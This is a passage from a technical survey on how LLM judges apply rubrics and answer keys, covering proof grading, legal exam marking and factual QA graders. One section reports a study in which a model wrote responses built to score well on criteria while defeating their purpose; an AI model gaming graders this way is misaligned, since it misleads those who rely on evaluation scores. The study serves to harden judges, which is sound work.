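| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.131 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

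The whole rubric was sometimes itself an answer key, so the result doesn't favour judgment criteria over answer keys. In the biology test, both methods used an expert-written list of up to 22 items for each question. Splitting the list reduced the weaker judges' errors and slightly increased GPT-4.1's. With only 48 questions, the differences are uncertain, but they suggest that a weak judge may lose track of a long list and do better with one item at a time. Three research assistants with no more than introductory biology used the same lists and had an average error of 0.187, similar to GPT-4o mini with the whole list.

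The essay rubric was a general description of six levels of writing. Splitting it into sub-criteria gave the judge more questions to answer but no new information for answering them. A model also produced the sub-criteria and their weights, which were tuned on artificial examples, so the test compares an expert's rubric with a model's rewrite of it. For harmful requests, the scale may explain much of why splitting made the results worse. Three people had each labelled a response harmful or not, so the score was 0 or the maximum whenever they agreed, whereas a weighted sum of nine sub-criteria can easily fall in between.

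More detailed wording didn't reliably help. When a model rewrote the rubrics with added rules and examples, GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests rose from 0.098 to 0.436, while its error on essays hardly changed. Yeadon and colleagues cite a thermodynamics exam on which finer-grained rubrics made a model's grading less accurate.

The headline figure in the RAND report, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, mainly measures the difference between models, because it compares the tested judges with weaker models that also had the whole rubric in one prompt. The table gives the comparison of methods. All the judges were non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may handle both long lists and separate criteria better.

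### Tightening a criterion without stating the answer

A rubric writer who can't state the answer can still leave less for the judge to decide. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses seven kinds of repair on general criteria, which are meant for many different prompts.

| Repair | Example | What it gives the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability condition | A criterion about complete code gives 0 if the prompt doesn't ask for code | When to use the criterion |
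| Do-not-reward clause | Headings and bullet points that add no content earn nothing | A misleading sign of quality |
| Example of an undeserving response | Citing papers without discussing them doesn't show expertise | A known way to fool the judge |
| Observable wording | "Good reasoning" becomes naming assumptions, deriving steps and drawing conclusions that follow | A list of things to look for |
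| Splitting | "Helpful, accurate, and safe" becomes three criteria | Separate decisions |
| Maximum score | A response with a verifiably false claim gets at most 2 out of 5 | A threshold |
| Non-compensation rule | If correctness scores below 3, the total is at most 2 | A limit on trade-offs |

These repairs help with the list and the threshold but not with the facts. A cap on responses with false claims would penalize the £1.2 million answer only if the judge knew the claim was false. For the accounting question, an author could add that defining each method separately doesn't count as a comparison, and that the response must apply all three to the same stake. This would make "compares the methods" much clearer, but the judge would still have to know how each method works.

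To test the repairs, Roy and colleagues had one model write responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. DeepSeek-V3 judged them, and a third model, which didn't see the scores, decided which high-scoring responses were exploits. The repairs reduced the share of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. When the researchers accepted a larger loss of agreement, the share fell to 29.9%. The exact rates are doubtful, since in a check people confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the third model had identified. Stronger attackers might also find more exploits.

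The repaired criteria were no better at predicting which of two ordinary responses people preferred. Accuracy was 65.0% before the repairs and 64.9% after. A different method, which kept only the criteria on which preferred responses tended to score higher, raised it to 68.6%. But judges with no rubric did about as well. When choosing directly between responses, DeepSeek-V3 picked the preferred one 67.8% of the time without a rubric and 68.6% with the selected one. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, the figures were 66.4% and 65.8%. These results suggest that a general rubric adds little to a judge's existing ability to assess quality, though it may make the judge harder to fool.

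Requiring the judge to quote the passage that satisfies each criterion, such as the sentence on how the equity method treats dividends, makes its verdict easier to check. If the judge can't find a passage, it is more likely to detect the omission, and if it quotes a false sentence, a reviewer can check that sentence without reading the whole response. Nagl recommends a quoted passage for each criterion but points out that a quotation doesn't prove the criterion is met. For example, a judge that accepts the £1.2 million figure as correct will quote it as evidence of accuracy.

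Tools can supply some of the facts a judge needs. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, a small judge can run short programs to check a response. One prompt required the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times. Response A had 16 and B had 13. The judge counted them with a program and preferred A in all six runs, while another judge, which could only read the responses, preferred B every time. A program like this checks the text of a response. To check facts about accounting or medicine, the judge would need a search tool or a trusted source.

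The same system, ReVeR, divides criteria into hard rules, which a response either satisfies or doesn't, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. Hard rules include requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish, and many of them work as answer keys. Principles name qualities such as accuracy or vivid language. The response that satisfies more hard rules wins, and the principles decide only when the responses tie. On 123 instruction-following prompts, the results were:

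| What decided between the two responses | Share of pairs | Agreement with the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| Principles | 35.0% | 43.4% |

In the table, the principles did worse than a coin flip, but they decided only about 43 pairs (35% of 123 prompts), and these were probably harder because the hard rules couldn't separate them. Across a larger set of benchmarks, the principles favoured the better response in 58% to 59% of such ties, so they carry some information, but not much.

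ReVeR also trained the model that writes the rubrics, rewarding it when the preferred response scored higher. On instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%, and many of the new principles named generic qualities such as accuracy. Agreement with the experts' choices rose only from 61.0% to 62.1%. The rubric writer received no reward for a tie, and scores from 0 to 100 rarely tie, so the training favoured principles even though the judge applied them less accurately than hard rules.

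## Correct responses that differ from the expected answer

An author writes the criteria before seeing any response, so a correct response may not be the one the author had in mind. Take an invented law question. A customer orders a bicycle online. The shop's system charges the customer's card and sends an e-mail saying that the shop is now processing the order. The shop then refuses to deliver because it had listed the wrong price. Can the customer demand the bicycle? The author expects a yes, because the e-mail accepted the order and so concluded a contract. Suppose that lawyers could also defend a no. A correct response can then depart from the expected answer in four ways:

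- It gives the same content in other words, such as "the shop was bound once it wrote that it was handling the order".
- It makes a correct point that the author omitted, such as that the customer could also withdraw from an online purchase.
- It reaches the same conclusion by another valid method, for example by arguing that charging the card was the acceptance.
- It reaches another defensible conclusion, namely that automatic messages only acknowledge an order, so there is no contract.

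The table shows what usually happens if the answer-key criterion is "states that the e-mail accepted the order" and the judgment criterion is "gives a legally sound answer".

| Departure | Key, weak judge | Key, strong judge | Judgment criterion, weak judge | Judgment criterion, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other words | Credits it unless the wording is unusual | Credits it | Relies on its own view of the law | Credits it |
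| Omitted point | Gives nothing for it | Sees its value but has no marks for it | May reward it, but may also reward a false point | Credits it |
| Other method | Rejects it | Sees that it is valid but may follow the key | Can't tell it from an invalid method | Credits it if it can follow the argument |
| Other conclusion | Rejects it | Sees a conflict with the key and may reject it | Can't tell it from a mistake | Can credit it, though experts may disagree about the mark |

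A strong judge given an answer key may be able to detect that a response is correct and that the criterion is too narrow. But judges mostly follow plausible keys, even false ones, so it may still grade the response by the key.

### Same content in other words

Different wording is mainly a problem for programs that grade by matching text. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people label 141 model responses to factual questions as correct or incorrect. A program that required an exact match with a reference answer rejected 48 of the 115 correct responses and accepted none of the 26 incorrect ones. A program that only required the response to contain a reference answer rejected 19 correct responses and accepted 2 incorrect ones. So 29 of the 48 correct responses that failed the exact match did contain a reference answer and were rejected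 only because of the words around it.

Language models handle this much better. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, even the small Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every response that matched the key. The remaining difficulty is recognizing equivalences that require knowledge of the subject.

### Correct answers missing from the reference

When a long response makes a correct point that the key omits, the response usually loses no marks directly. Two responses that cover everything on the key get the same score, even if one of them also warns the customer about a deadline that the key's author forgot. In a short factual answer, though, the omitted point may be the whole answer, and then the response gets no credit.

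Feng and colleagues found correct answers labeled as incorrect in EVOUNA, a collection that pairs answers from five question-answering systems with lists of reference answers. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labeled incorrect are factually correct, while about 4% of those labeled correct are wrong. The reference answers can be incomplete, out of date or partly mistaken.

These gaps also affect model judges that are given only the references. On 26 answers that EVOUNA counted as incorrect but annotators found correct, such judges gave average scores of 0.291 to 0.339 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.645 to 0.780 for judges that also received retrieved facts. The 26 answers are a worst case because the researchers selected exactly those on which the reference-based labels were wrong.

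A later test used 998 new answers, and annotators checked 400 of them against the facts. The table shows how much of the score each grader wrongly withheld from correct answers and how much it wrongly gave to incorrect ones. All the model judges were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Grader | Average score withheld from correct answers | Average score given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 |
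| Answer contains a reference | 0.284 | 0.058 |
| Model judge with references, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| Model judge with references, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

FactForm, the researchers' own grader, accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise, its judge consults a note based on Wikipedia passages retrieved using only the question. Compared with the five-point judge, FactForm halved the credit lost on correct answers and gave wrong answers almost the same credit. But it gave wrong answers more than twice as much credit as the binary judge did. The binary judge rarely accepts an answer that isn't on the reference list, so it accepts few wrong answers but also rejects about a fifth of the correct ones.

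Because these errors nearly all go in one direction, they don't cancel out over many answers. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose a rule for adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers. A system that gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 then withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than with the unadjusted confidence, and only 8 more wrong ones. The labels had marked correct answers as wrong when they were missing from the list, so the chosen rule lowered the model's confidence in such answers. On a new set of questions, the damage was smaller and might have been due to chance.

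### Another valid method

When a marking scheme follows one solution, the judge can credit a different method only if it can work out what that method achieves. Even a judge that can check an alternative proof must still decide how many marks to give if the proof is incomplete.

The experts who reviewed draft schemes for Ma and colleagues noticed this problem. The schemes, which a model had written, usually gave partial credit for steps of the official solution. The official scheme for Problem 1 of the 2024 United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad instead gave partial credit according to how strong a bound a contestant had proved. If a problem asks for a proof that some quantity is at most 10, and a contestant proves by an unexpected method that it is at most 20, a scheme based on bounds can give credit, but one based on the official solution's steps may give none. The experts attributed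 this flaw in the drafts to the model's inability to anticipate other strategies without explicit examples.

Even a fairly strong judge with a key can fail to recognise a correct proof because its form is unexpected. ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues built, gives o3 the reference solution and the marking scheme and combines five runs. It under-marked 12.2% of the proofs by more than one point and over-marked 10.8%. The researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the runs differed from the expert mark by at least two points. One, by DeepSeek-R1, began with incorrect equations, abandoned them and then gave a valid solution. Human markers grade the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt and gave scores near zero. Another proof took a valid approach using coordinates but mislabelled one point, and ProofGrader treated every later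 step that used the point as unproven.

### Another defensible conclusion in law

Two good answers to a legal question can reach contradictory conclusions from the same assumptions, unlike two valid mathematical proofs. A grader who knows the law but has only the author's solution may therefore see an answer that contradicts the solution and still deserves a high mark.

Under German law, examiners in exams that control access to a profession must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons, even if it differs from the expected answer. Nagl explains that this answer latitude (*Antwortspielraum*) follows from the constitutional freedom of occupation. Courts largely leave it to examiners to judge how persuasive or well structured an answer is, but they fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong.

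Under the rule, a candidate who denies that the bicycle shop made a contract can't lose points for that conclusion alone, but can still lose them for a thin argument. A criterion that gives points only for concluding "there was a contract" breaks the rule, because a well-argued denial earns nothing. A judgment criterion such as "argues the point convincingly" allows either conclusion. However, a weak judge can't tell a defensible denial from one that misstates the law, so it may accept the good answer only by accepting the bad one too.

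A second rule concerns follow-on errors (*Folgefehler*), which are steps that are wrong only because an earlier decision was wrong. The examiner may not count the same error twice, but decides how much weight the follow-on error still has. Suppose the shop had to deliver within 30 days of the contract, which was dated 1 April, so the deadline was 1 May. A candidate who wrongly dates the contract to 1 March and concludes that the deadline was 31 March has made one mistake. If the answer key has a separate criterion for each date, the candidate loses marks for both.

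To avoid this, the judge has to work out what would follow from the candidate's date. That is easy when the next step is to add 30 days. In a long legal argument, the judge has to work through a version of the case that the answer key doesn't cover, so the key is little help. ProofGrader had the same difficulty in mathematics. In some of the failures that Ma and colleagues inspected, it withheld the marks for several steps because of a single flaw and also made a general deduction for a major error because of the same flaw. One proof that handled several cases correctly received 0 out of 7.

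The marking scheme for the olympiad problem about polynomials makes it easy to penalize the same gap twice. It deducts one mark for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that two roots differ, but that fact is also part of a step worth two marks. A judge that withholds those two marks and also applies the deduction gives 4 out of 7, when the correct score under the scheme is 6.

### When one conclusion removes the next step

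A defensible conclusion can also change which questions arise. Nagl gives an example in which question A, worth four points, decides whether the candidate reaches step B, worth six. In the bicycle case, A could be whether there was a contract, and B whether the shop can cancel it because of the wrong price. If a candidate defensibly concludes that there was no contract, there is nothing to cancel, so B doesn't arise.

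The table applies two ways of calculating the total to three invented answers.

| Answer | Points earned | Share of ten points | Share of the points that arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the contract, with an excellent argument | 4 | 40% | 100% |
| Denies the contract, with an adequate argument | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| Affirms the contract with an excellent argument, then treats cancellation adequately | 4 + 3 | 70% | 70% |

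Marking out of ten is unfair to the first candidate, who reached a conclusion the examiner accepts, did everything it required, and still lost six points. If this were the whole exam, the candidate would fail under the conversion that *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses for German case solutions, where 40% becomes 3 grade points out of 18 and the pass mark is 4.

A total of four points is unfair to the third candidate, who argued the first question as well as the first candidate did and went on to a second, larger question. The third candidate gets 10 grade points, while the first gets all 18. The four-point total also gives the first question too much weight, since one lost point takes away 25% of the total for a candidate who denies the contract and 10% for one who affirms it.

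Choosing between four and ten doesn't solve this, because the two candidates didn't have the same opportunity to show what they could do. Nagl concludes that the examiner needs a rule that gives both paths comparable scoring opportunities, based on the quality of the performance rather than its length. The standard formula from the first section, points earned divided by points available, can't do this.

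Applying such a rule also requires knowing why a response doesn't discuss B. A weak judge with a key can see that B is missing, but it needs legal knowledge to find out why. The candidate may have defensibly denied A, in which case they have omitted nothing. They may have wrongly denied A, which is a mistake whose consequences the examiner should not penalise again. Or they may have affirmed A and forgotten the next step, which was necessary. If the task asks for an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*), candidates have to discuss B whatever they decide about A. If an answer contradicts itself, the judge must not simply choose whichever path earns the most points.

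### How model judges treat legal answers that differ

The best direct evidence on solutions that take different legal routes comes from *BenGER*. Nagl and colleagues used 45 solutions to 15 cases, a third written by people alone, a third by people using AI and a third by models. Three people graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The main model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a reference solution and instructions to credit defensible alternatives and not to penalize the same error twice.

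The judge and the human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from the reference solution's. The second kind of disagreement persisted despite the instructions, and it is what one would expect if the judge relied too heavily on the reference solution's reasoning.

It is hard to say how large the problem is. The judge agreed well with people overall about whether the result was correct, with a correlation of 0.76 for solutions by people and 0.62 for those by models, but these figures don't separate solutions that followed the reference's route from those that didn't. Nagl and colleagues also found that, compared with the human graders, the judge gave lower marks to solutions that shared more words with the reference. So it wasn't simply rewarding similar wording, but it could still have been unfair to solutions that took a different legal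 route.

A controlled test would change one conclusion in a good solution to a defensible alternative and check whether the mark stays the same. It would also introduce an early mistake, keep the later steps consistent with it, and check how much the mark falls. As of October 2026, Nagl had found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested in either way.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* examines a related problem, in which graders disagree about how many points an answer should lose for differing from the reference answer. On one question about company law, three of the answers reached the right conclusion without naming the provision that the reference answer treats as decisive. The grading rules give 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which range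 applies when the decisive provision is missing. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

All 26 model judges in the study received the same reference answer and grading rules as the examiners. Twenty-two gave the three answers an average of at least 5, in or near the majority's range, and three others gave averages between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the stricter examiner, with an average of 2.33, but it scored the three answers 1, 5.5 and 0.5, so even it didn't apply the stricter reading consistently.

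Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro named the missing provision in their explanations for all three answers but still gave 5.5 to 7 points. GPT-5.4 Mini gave 7.5 to 8, typically with the explanation that the conclusion was right but the reasoning was wrong or incomplete. It seems to have graded only the part that it could compare with the reference answer.

The study shows that many model judges can agree on one reading of a rubric when qualified people are split between two. Adding more judges then makes the majority reading look more certain without representing the other. Choosing a judge for its agreement with the average examiner has a similar effect, because a judge that applied the stricter reading would score worse. With only three disputed answers to a single question, the study can't show how common this is. It also doesn't show that model judges reject minority legal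 opinions, because those answers didn't take an alternative route.

### Wrong responses that look like the key

An answer key can also lead a judge to accept a wrong response that has the expected parts but not the substance. Some proofs that ProofGrader scored too high had the sections, lemmas and final condition expected from the marking scheme, but their central claim was false. In one, o3 made several correct algebraic steps and then rewrote a key condition incorrectly, so it claimed that a whole range of values would always work.

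Ma and colleagues describe two related failures of ProofGrader. It sometimes treated a fatal error as a missing justification. One proof by DeepSeek-R1 depended on the claim that a certain function is never negative. Simple counterexamples disprove this claim, but ProofGrader still gave the proof partial credit. It also accepted elaborate methods too readily. A proof by Gemini defined a system of heights for a set of paths without checking that the paths don't cross or that the resulting order is consistent, though the whole argument depended on both.

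A scheme can encourage such errors. The experts who reviewed the draft schemes complained that many gave partial credit for stating a lemma, definition or formula, even if the response did not prove it or show why it mattered.

Removing the key would not solve the problem, because o3 over-marks poor proofs more without one. The researchers read the 20 proofs on which its marks with and without the reference solution and scheme differed most, by at least 4 points. In 80% of them, sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. The key evidently helps o3 detect many impressive but wrong proofs, and ProofGrader's failures are among the errors that remain even with a key.

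The same thing can happen in law. Nagl describes the Polish appeals-chamber study, in which models also wrote judgments for the practical part of the exam. A grading model that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three of these judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The grading model may have found most of the expected parts without recognising that one error made the whole judgment unacceptable. A rule that such an error means failure might have helped, but nobody has tested this on these judgments.

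### When an answer key still makes fewer mistakes

Whether to use an answer key depends partly on how many correct responses will differ from it. As an invented example, suppose that half of the responses are correct. With an answer key, a weak judge accepts 95% of the correct responses that match the key, 20% of the correct ones that differ from it, and 10% of the wrong ones. With a judgment criterion, the same judge accepts 90% of all correct responses but also 45% of the wrong ones.

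Suppose a judge grades 100 correct and 100 wrong responses, and 20 of the correct ones differ from the expected answer. With the answer key, the judge accepts 76 of the 80 expected responses and 4 of the 20 unexpected ones, and rejects 90 of the wrong ones, so 170 of its 200 verdicts (85%) are right. With the judgment-based criterion, it accepts 90 of the correct responses and rejects 55 of the wrong ones, so 145 verdicts (72.5%) are right.

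If *u* is the share of correct responses that are unexpected, the share of right verdicts with the key is

0.5 × (0.95 × (1 − *u*) + 0.20 × *u*) + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.925 − 0.375*u*

The judgment criterion always gives 0.725 here, so the two are equal when *u* is 0.20 / 0.375, or about 53%. The key produces fewer mistakes when less than that share of the correct responses is unexpected.

A stronger judge lowers the threshold. If it still accepts 90% of correct responses under the judgment criterion but only 15% of wrong ones, its share of right verdicts is 0.875, and the threshold falls to 0.05 / 0.375, or about 13%.

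| Unexpected share of correct responses | Answer key | Judgment criterion, weak judge | Judgment criterion, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| 25% | 83.1% | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 73.8% | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| 75% | 64.4% | 72.5% | 87.5% |

The table assumes that the stronger judge applies the key exactly as the weak one does. If the stronger judge used its own knowledge to accept half of the unexpected correct responses instead of 20%, its threshold would be about 22% instead of 13%.

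The thresholds also depend on how many responses are correct and on how bad each kind of error is. If 80% of responses are correct, the weak judge's leniency causes fewer errors, so its threshold falls from 53% to about 18%. If accepting a wrong response is twice as bad as rejecting a correct one, as it might be for medical advice, the weak judge does better with the key unless every correct response differs from the expected answer.

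The total number of mistakes also doesn't show who they affect. In the example with 20 unexpected correct responses, the key is more accurate overall but rejects 16 of the 20, while the judgment criterion rejects only 2. A developer comparing models might accept that, but a German examiner can't, because every candidate with a defensible solution has a right not to have it marked wrong, however accurate the other marks are.

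## Answer keys that allow other methods

An author who wants fewer false rejections can keep the answer key. The prompt can permit departures from the key, the key can cover several methods, or the judge can decline to grade responses that the key doesn't cover. Each design leaves some judgment to the judge.

| Design | What the author still decides | What the judge has to decide | What researchers have tested |
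|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative-approach policy | The role and marks of each step | Whether an unexpected step is valid, and which listed step it replaces | Flexible against strict wording, on all proofs together |
| Nearest known solution | Which solutions are known | Which of them the response resembles | The whole procedure, but not how it treats responses unlike any known solution |
| Milestones | The intermediate results | Whether the argument for each result is valid | Against rubrics based on steps |
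| Separate scored paths | The steps of each path | Which path the response follows | Nothing separately |
| Criteria open to either conclusion | The issues to argue | How good the argument is | Nothing directly |
| Referral | The key for expected responses | Whether a response is unexpected | Only related procedures |

### Mapping an unexpected proof to the scheme

An alternative-approach policy is an instruction to credit valid methods that the marking scheme does not list. Ma and colleagues wrote one for the judges in ProofBench. It calls the scheme advisory and ranks mathematical validity first, the problem's own constraints second, the scheme third and the reference solution last. Applied to a proof that takes another route, it amounts to five steps:

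1. Check that the reasoning is valid.
2. For each step of the proof, find the checkpoint in the scheme that has the same logical role.
3. Award that checkpoint's marks if the proof justifies the step, and only some of them if the justification is thin.
4. Deduct marks only for faults that the proof actually contains. Leaving out a listed step is not a fault if the method doesn't need it.
5. If two items in the scheme fill the same logical gap, award only the larger.

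In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write proofs and adapted this policy for their judge. One of their marking schemes is for a problem about a sequence that starts at 1. Each later term is the number of divisors of the previous term, plus a fixed number *c*. With *c* = 3, the sequence runs 1, 4, 6, 7, 5 and then stays at 5. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats for every *c*.

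The scheme is written for a proof that starts from an inequality for *d*(*m*), the number of divisors of *m*. A response might never state such an inequality and rely instead on the fact that *d*(*m*)/*m* tends to 0 as *m* grows.

| Checkpoint in the scheme | Marks | Step of the response with the same role |
|---|---|---|
| States or proves *d*(*m*) ≤ *m*/2 + 1, or a stronger bound | 1 | Recalls that *d*(*m*)/*m* tends to 0 |
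| Shows that a large term is followed by a smaller one | 2 | Chooses *M* so that *d*(*m*) + *c* < *m* for every *m* above *M* |
| Concludes that the sequence is bounded | 2 | Adds that the terms following those up to *M* can't exceed some fixed number |
| Shows that some value must repeat | 1 | The same step |
| Concludes that the sequence is periodic | 1 | The same step |

This proof earns 7 out of 7 under the policy, but a judge that looks for the listed inequality would give it 6. To apply the policy correctly, the judge has to know that *d*(*m*)/*m* tends to 0. Another response might use *d*(*m*) ≤ √*m* in the same place, which looks just as plausible but is false for *m* = 2, since 2 has two divisors. The scheme lists this mistake and deducts a mark for it, but no author can list every false replacement, so a weak judge that follows the policy may credit true and false ones alike.

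The policy also doesn't cover some incomplete proofs. A complete, valid proof gets all seven marks even if it skips checkpoints. But if a proof breaks off halfway and its method doesn't need the first checkpoint, the judge has to decide without guidance from the policy whether the proof has earned that checkpoint's mark.

Allowing other methods also does not guarantee that the judge will be flexible. ProofGrader uses this policy but still mishandled the coordinate proof with the mislabelled point.

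### What the instructions require

The flexible ProofBench prompt describes the reference solution as an anchor for "sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that it shows one way to earn full marks and doesn't rule out others. The strict prompt also allows for other valid solutions, but it requires the judge to follow the marking scheme, which usually follows the reference. A valid solution that takes a different route can therefore have no marks assigned to it.

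The strict prompt that Qu and colleagues used is less strict than its name suggests. It keeps the flexible prompt's rule about mapping steps to checkpoints, but makes the scheme mandatory and drops the sentence that protects reordered steps, different lemmas and shortcuts. It also replaces the instruction not to penalise the omission of an unnecessary step with one to "auto-penalize" omissions. In the divisor example, a judge could map the fact about *d*(*m*)/*m* to the first checkpoint and then deduct a mark because the inequality is missing.

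A third prompt in the same work, called OPC, does not allow other methods. It introduces the scheme as the steps of a correct proof and adds, "Any model should follow these steps."

### Flexible and strict judges in ProofBench

Ma and colleagues compared the flexible and strict prompts on three judges, all of which had the reference solution and the marking scheme. The table gives the MAE, the average signed error and a rank correlation for the three proofs of each problem.

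| Judge | MAE: flexible | MAE: strict | Signed error: flexible | Signed error: strict | Rank: flexible | Rank: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | −0.008 | −0.304 | 0.502 | 0.457 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | +0.762 | +0.396 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | +0.626 | +0.316 | 0.529 | 0.475 |

Flexible instructions worked well for o3, while strict ones reduced the error of the two weaker judges. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger models can reliably match other derivations to the grading scheme, but weaker ones need stricter instructions to avoid giving too much credit.

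The signed errors suggest a simpler explanation. The strict prompt lowered all three judges' marks by similar amounts, between 0.30 and 0.37. This made o4-mini and Gemini more accurate, because they had been too generous, and made o3 less accurate, because its marks had been about right. The strict prompt also made all three judges worse at ranking the proofs, which would be surprising if it had helped them understand the proofs better.

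We can roughly separate the two effects by splitting the average squared error into the square of the average signed error and a remainder. The remainder doesn't change if a judge adds the same amount to every mark.

| Judge and prompt | Squared error | Part due to general over- or under-marking | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, flexible | 1.62 | 0.00 | 1.62 |
| o3, strict | 2.02 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
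| o4-mini, flexible | 3.30 | 0.58 | 2.72 |
| o4-mini, strict | 2.95 | 0.16 | 2.79 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, flexible | 2.88 | 0.39 | 2.48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, strict | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

For o4-mini, the whole gain comes from less over-marking, and the rest of the error is slightly larger. For Gemini, about three quarters of the gain comes from less over-marking. These figures are approximate because the published squared errors are averages over problems. They suggest that a developer could keep the flexible prompt, subtract a constant from the marks and get most of the benefit without the worse ranking.

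The prompts also change the interpretation of an earlier result. Most judges in ProofBench did worse with the scheme and the solution than with the scheme alone, so the solution looked harmful. But judges given only the scheme were told to follow it exactly, while those given both got the flexible prompt. With strict instructions in both conditions, adding the solution raised the error by only 0.026 for o3, 0.032 for o4-mini and 0.089 for Gemini. The flexible wording therefore caused most of the apparent harm for o4-mini. It also caused o3's apparent benefit, because the solution didn't help o3 under strict instructions.

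### A weaker judge that did better with strict wording

Qu and colleagues' results suggest that strict wording can do more than lower the marks. They tested five prompts on GPT-OSS-20B with 438 human-marked solutions to 22 MathArena problems. To remove the effect of the judge's overall generosity, they subtracted its average mark for each problem from its marks for that problem's solutions, did the same with the human marks, and compared the results.

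For example, suppose people give three solutions marks of 0, 3 and 6. A judge that gives 1, 4 and 7 has an error of 0, because each of its marks is one point above the human mark. A judge that gives 3, 3 and 6 has an error of 1.33, although two of its three marks match the human marks.

| Prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| ProofBench, strict version | 1.21 |
| GIMO, which classifies each fault as a critical error or a gap in justification | 1.36 |
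| ProofBench, flexible version | 1.43 |
| Simple comparison with the scheme | 1.56 |
| OPC | 1.57 |

The strict version beat the flexible one by 0.22, possibly because the flexible prompt was more generous to some proofs than to others. If it led the judge to find an equivalent for nearly every missing step, it would raise the marks of poor proofs most, since they have the most steps missing. Lowering every mark by the same amount couldn't have produced this gap. Strictness alone doesn't explain it either, because OPC, the most literal prompt, did worst.

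Strict wording worsened the ranking in ProofBench but improved the relative marks here. The two studies used different judges, proofs, measures and strict prompts, so each result could hold in its own setting. Neither study reports separate results for proofs that took an unexpected route. If few proofs did, a judge given a strict prompt could reject all of them and still have the lower average error.

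Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the *RefGrader* researchers, come closer to measuring false rejections in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, because their judges call each proof correct or incorrect. They tested Qwen3-30B on 429 ProofBench proofs. When they added the marking scheme to one prompt, 61% of the proofs the model accepted were correct, up from 39%, but it accepted 85% of the correct proofs, down from 91%. The scheme thus prevented many false acceptances but added some false rejections. The study doesn't show whether the wrongly rejected proofs had used other methods.

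The wording around a key affects how many correct proofs the grader rejects. On a second set of 204 proofs, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B the same rubrics in three different prompts. It accepted 99.9% and 98.3% of the correct proofs with two of them, but only 89.5% with the third. With each prompt, 44% to 47% of the proofs it accepted were correct. The published figures imply that at most about 34 of the 204 proofs were correct, so the third prompt led the model to reject about three or four more correct proofs than the other two did.

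### RefGrader's choice among known solutions

Instead of asking the judge to adapt a scheme for one solution, *RefGrader* looks for a solution that resembles the response. Mahdavi and colleagues collected solutions from AoPS, a forum where people discuss competition problems. A model then grades each proof in five steps:

1. **Group the known solutions.** The model reduces each one to between two and five main ideas. Solutions with the same ideas in the same order form a group, and the clearest short solution represents it.
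2. **Pick the nearest group.** The model extracts the main ideas of the response and compares them with those of each group.
3. **Analyse the chosen solution.** The model explains what each main idea achieves and lists the smaller steps that it requires.
4. **Write a rubric.** The model divides 7 points among the main ideas in whole numbers, and may set deductions of half a point for missing smaller steps.
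5. **Grade the response.** The model looks for errors directly and for contradictions with the chosen solution, and then applies the rubric.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't depend on the proof being graded, so a developer can do them once for each problem and reuse the results. Only the matching and grading have to be repeated for each proof. A strong model could therefore prepare the rubrics and a weak one apply them, but Mahdavi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout.

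The matching rule ranks known solutions by how many of their opening ideas match the response's, in order, and uses later matches only to break ties. Suppose one known solution reduces the problem to a small case, applies the pigeonhole principle and then uses Rolle's theorem. Another sets up an induction and counts sign changes. A response that reduces the problem to a small case, sets up an induction and counts sign changes shares one opening idea with the first solution and none with the second. The rule picks the first, although two of the response's three ideas match the second.

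If a response isn't close to any known solution, the procedure still chooses one. The matching prompt has no option for "none of these", and if all the groups score zero, the procedure picks the first on the list. The model then writes a rubric for an unrelated solution. Worse, the grading step treats a contradiction with the chosen solution as proof of an error in the response. Two correct proofs can't contradict each other, but they may use the same letter for different quantities or divide the cases differently, and a judge could mistake this for a contradiction. Mahdavi and colleagues don't report how accurate the grades are for responses far from every known solution. Adding a "none" option would at least let the model flag that its rubric doesn't fit.

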